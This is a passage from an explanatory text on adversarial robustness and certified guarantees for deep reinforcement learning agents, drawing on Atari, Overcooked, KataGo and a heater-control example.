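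| Change to the picture | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack computed from the network | 15 | −20.8 |
| Brightness and contrast | 17 | −21.0 |
| Blur | 18 | −21.0 |
| Rotation by 1.4 or 3 degrees | 2 | −20.6 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 13 | −21.0 |
| Compression artefacts | 17 | −19.4 |
| Slight change of perspective | 1 | −20.9 |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the computed attack. In a third game, JamesBond, they did at least as much in every case, and a change in brightness and contrast cut the game score to 45, compared with 285 under the attack. Korkmaz also measured how different the pictures look, using a measure that matches human judgements of similarity. In Pong, the change of perspective was just as harmful as the attack but less visible, with a difference of 0.014 compared with 0.61. But researchers developed that measure for ordinary images, and it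 may be less reliable for the plain graphics of an Atari game.

Korkmaz also reports that agents trained to resist bounded perturbations, including those with certified training, were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these changes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this work that certified adversarial training limits an agent's ability to generalise. Nie and colleagues draw the safer conclusion that such agents may remain sensitive to changes of this kind. In Oikarinen and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the robustly trained agent did as well as the ordinary one on new levels, so robust training doesn't always harm generalisation.

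A developer could certify a policy against shifts or rotations directly, since a shift of up to two pixels in each direction gives only 25 pictures to check per frame. But that certificate would not cover blur or a change in lighting.

### When the observation is correct

The tests so far change the network's input or how it computes, but not the true state. A policy can also fail when its observations are correct, because someone has rearranged its surroundings. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which an agent controls two cooks making and serving onion soup. Before the game starts, an adversary can make at most three small changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. All the resulting situations can arise in normal play.

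The adversary uses the network's gradients to estimate which objects would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. The next table shows Wang and Liu's results, averaged over six kitchen layouts. Radial trains on computed bounds, here for changes of up to 1/255 in each input. The last row is Wang and Liu's own method, which first trains the agent to act much as usual in altered kitchens and then continues reinforcement learning in them.

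| Training method | Normal kitchen | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Radial | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Even randomly placed objects cut the ordinary agent's score by almost nine-tenths. Radial helped a little, but it lowered the score in a normal kitchen by a third and did far worse than simply varying the starting kitchens. Radial was designed for a different problem, false observations. A certificate against false observations guarantees that the agent will act as if it saw the true kitchen. If the true kitchen contains an unfamiliar onion, the agent may choose badly even when it sees the kitchen correctly.

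Wang and Liu also trained their method on kitchens produced by the attack algorithm they used to test it, so its advantage might be smaller against a different adversary.

Errors in actions are another separate problem. A motor may deliver less torque than the policy requests, or an attacker may alter the command on its way to the motor. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, model an adversary who adds an error $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ to each action. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case value satisfies

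$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\, Q(s', a'+\delta)\Bigr]$$

Alternating between computing this value and improving the policy provably converges to an optimal policy. No such general result holds for memoryless policies under false observations, but an agent with faulty motors still observes its true state. In practice, the method uses a learned network for $Q$ and a gradient search for $\delta$, so the trained policy has no certificate.

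Such errors remain even with perfect sensors. If the steering of the vehicle from the previous section can be off by 0.1 metres per step, the vehicle can end up 0.2 metres from the line even though its sensors give its true position.

Guarantees against false observations and against altered actions can nevertheless be combined. Suppose a verifier proves that false observations never change any component of a robot's action by more than 0.05 in any state. An adversary who falsifies observations can then do no more harm than one who alters each component by up to 0.05, so a proved lower bound on the return against the second adversary also holds against the first.

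In board games, the adversary can attack by making legal moves. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that consistently beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than human players, even though the opponent played poorly by normal standards. The opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo received every position correctly, so limiting observation error would not have prevented these losses.

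In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions of this type, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variants of the same trick. These attacks show that particular policies fail, but they don't prove that no defence can work.

### Always taking the same action

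A policy that ignores its observations has a perfect action certification rate, and the lower bound on its return can be exact but still low. If the agent in the obstacle simulation always drove straight ahead with the obstacle in its path, it would collide every time, and its certified lower bound would equal the −0.25 it receives for a collision.

The theory behind SortRL makes the same limit explicit. Let $\mathcal{R}(\pi,s)$ be the largest perturbation that leaves the action in state $s$ unchanged. Nie and colleagues show that if this radius is at least $\epsilon$ in every state, the policy's value under the worst adversary is at least its value without one:

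$$\mathcal{R}(\pi,s)\ge\epsilon \ \text{ for all } s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_\nu \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) \ge V_\pi(s) \ \text{ for all } s$$

The guarantee preserves the policy's existing performance but does not improve it. In the encounter where the ACAS Xu networks turn the aircraft back into the intruder's path, certifying them against every sensor error would guarantee that they still make that turn. SortRL's training reduces this problem slightly by widening a decision's margin only when the network's choice matches that of the teacher it copies. This avoids reinforcing copying errors, but it still makes the teacher's own mistakes harder to change.

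A narrow guarantee can still be useful, because many control systems specify a limit on sensor error. Under the international standard for platinum thermometers, a class A sensor may be off by at most 0.15 °C plus 0.2 per cent of the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 100 °C, that gives $\epsilon = 0.35$ °C. An engineer can take this limit from the data sheet and add the error of the electronics that read the sensor.

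Suppose a policy switches the heater of a tank that must stay below 105 °C, and the heater can raise the temperature by at most 1 °C between decisions. The tank starts cold and does not warm up while the heater is off. If the electronics add no error, a verifier only needs to prove that the policy switches the heater off at every reading of 103 °C or more. The heater is then on only when the true temperature is below 103.36 °C, so the tank never gets hotter than 104.36 °C.

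The proof works because it specifies the correct action at high temperatures, rather than only requiring the action to stay the same, and because it accounts for how fast the tank can heat up. It would not cover a broken wire, a sensor that has drifted out of tolerance or an attacker who replaces the reading, because the data sheet's limit does not apply in those cases.
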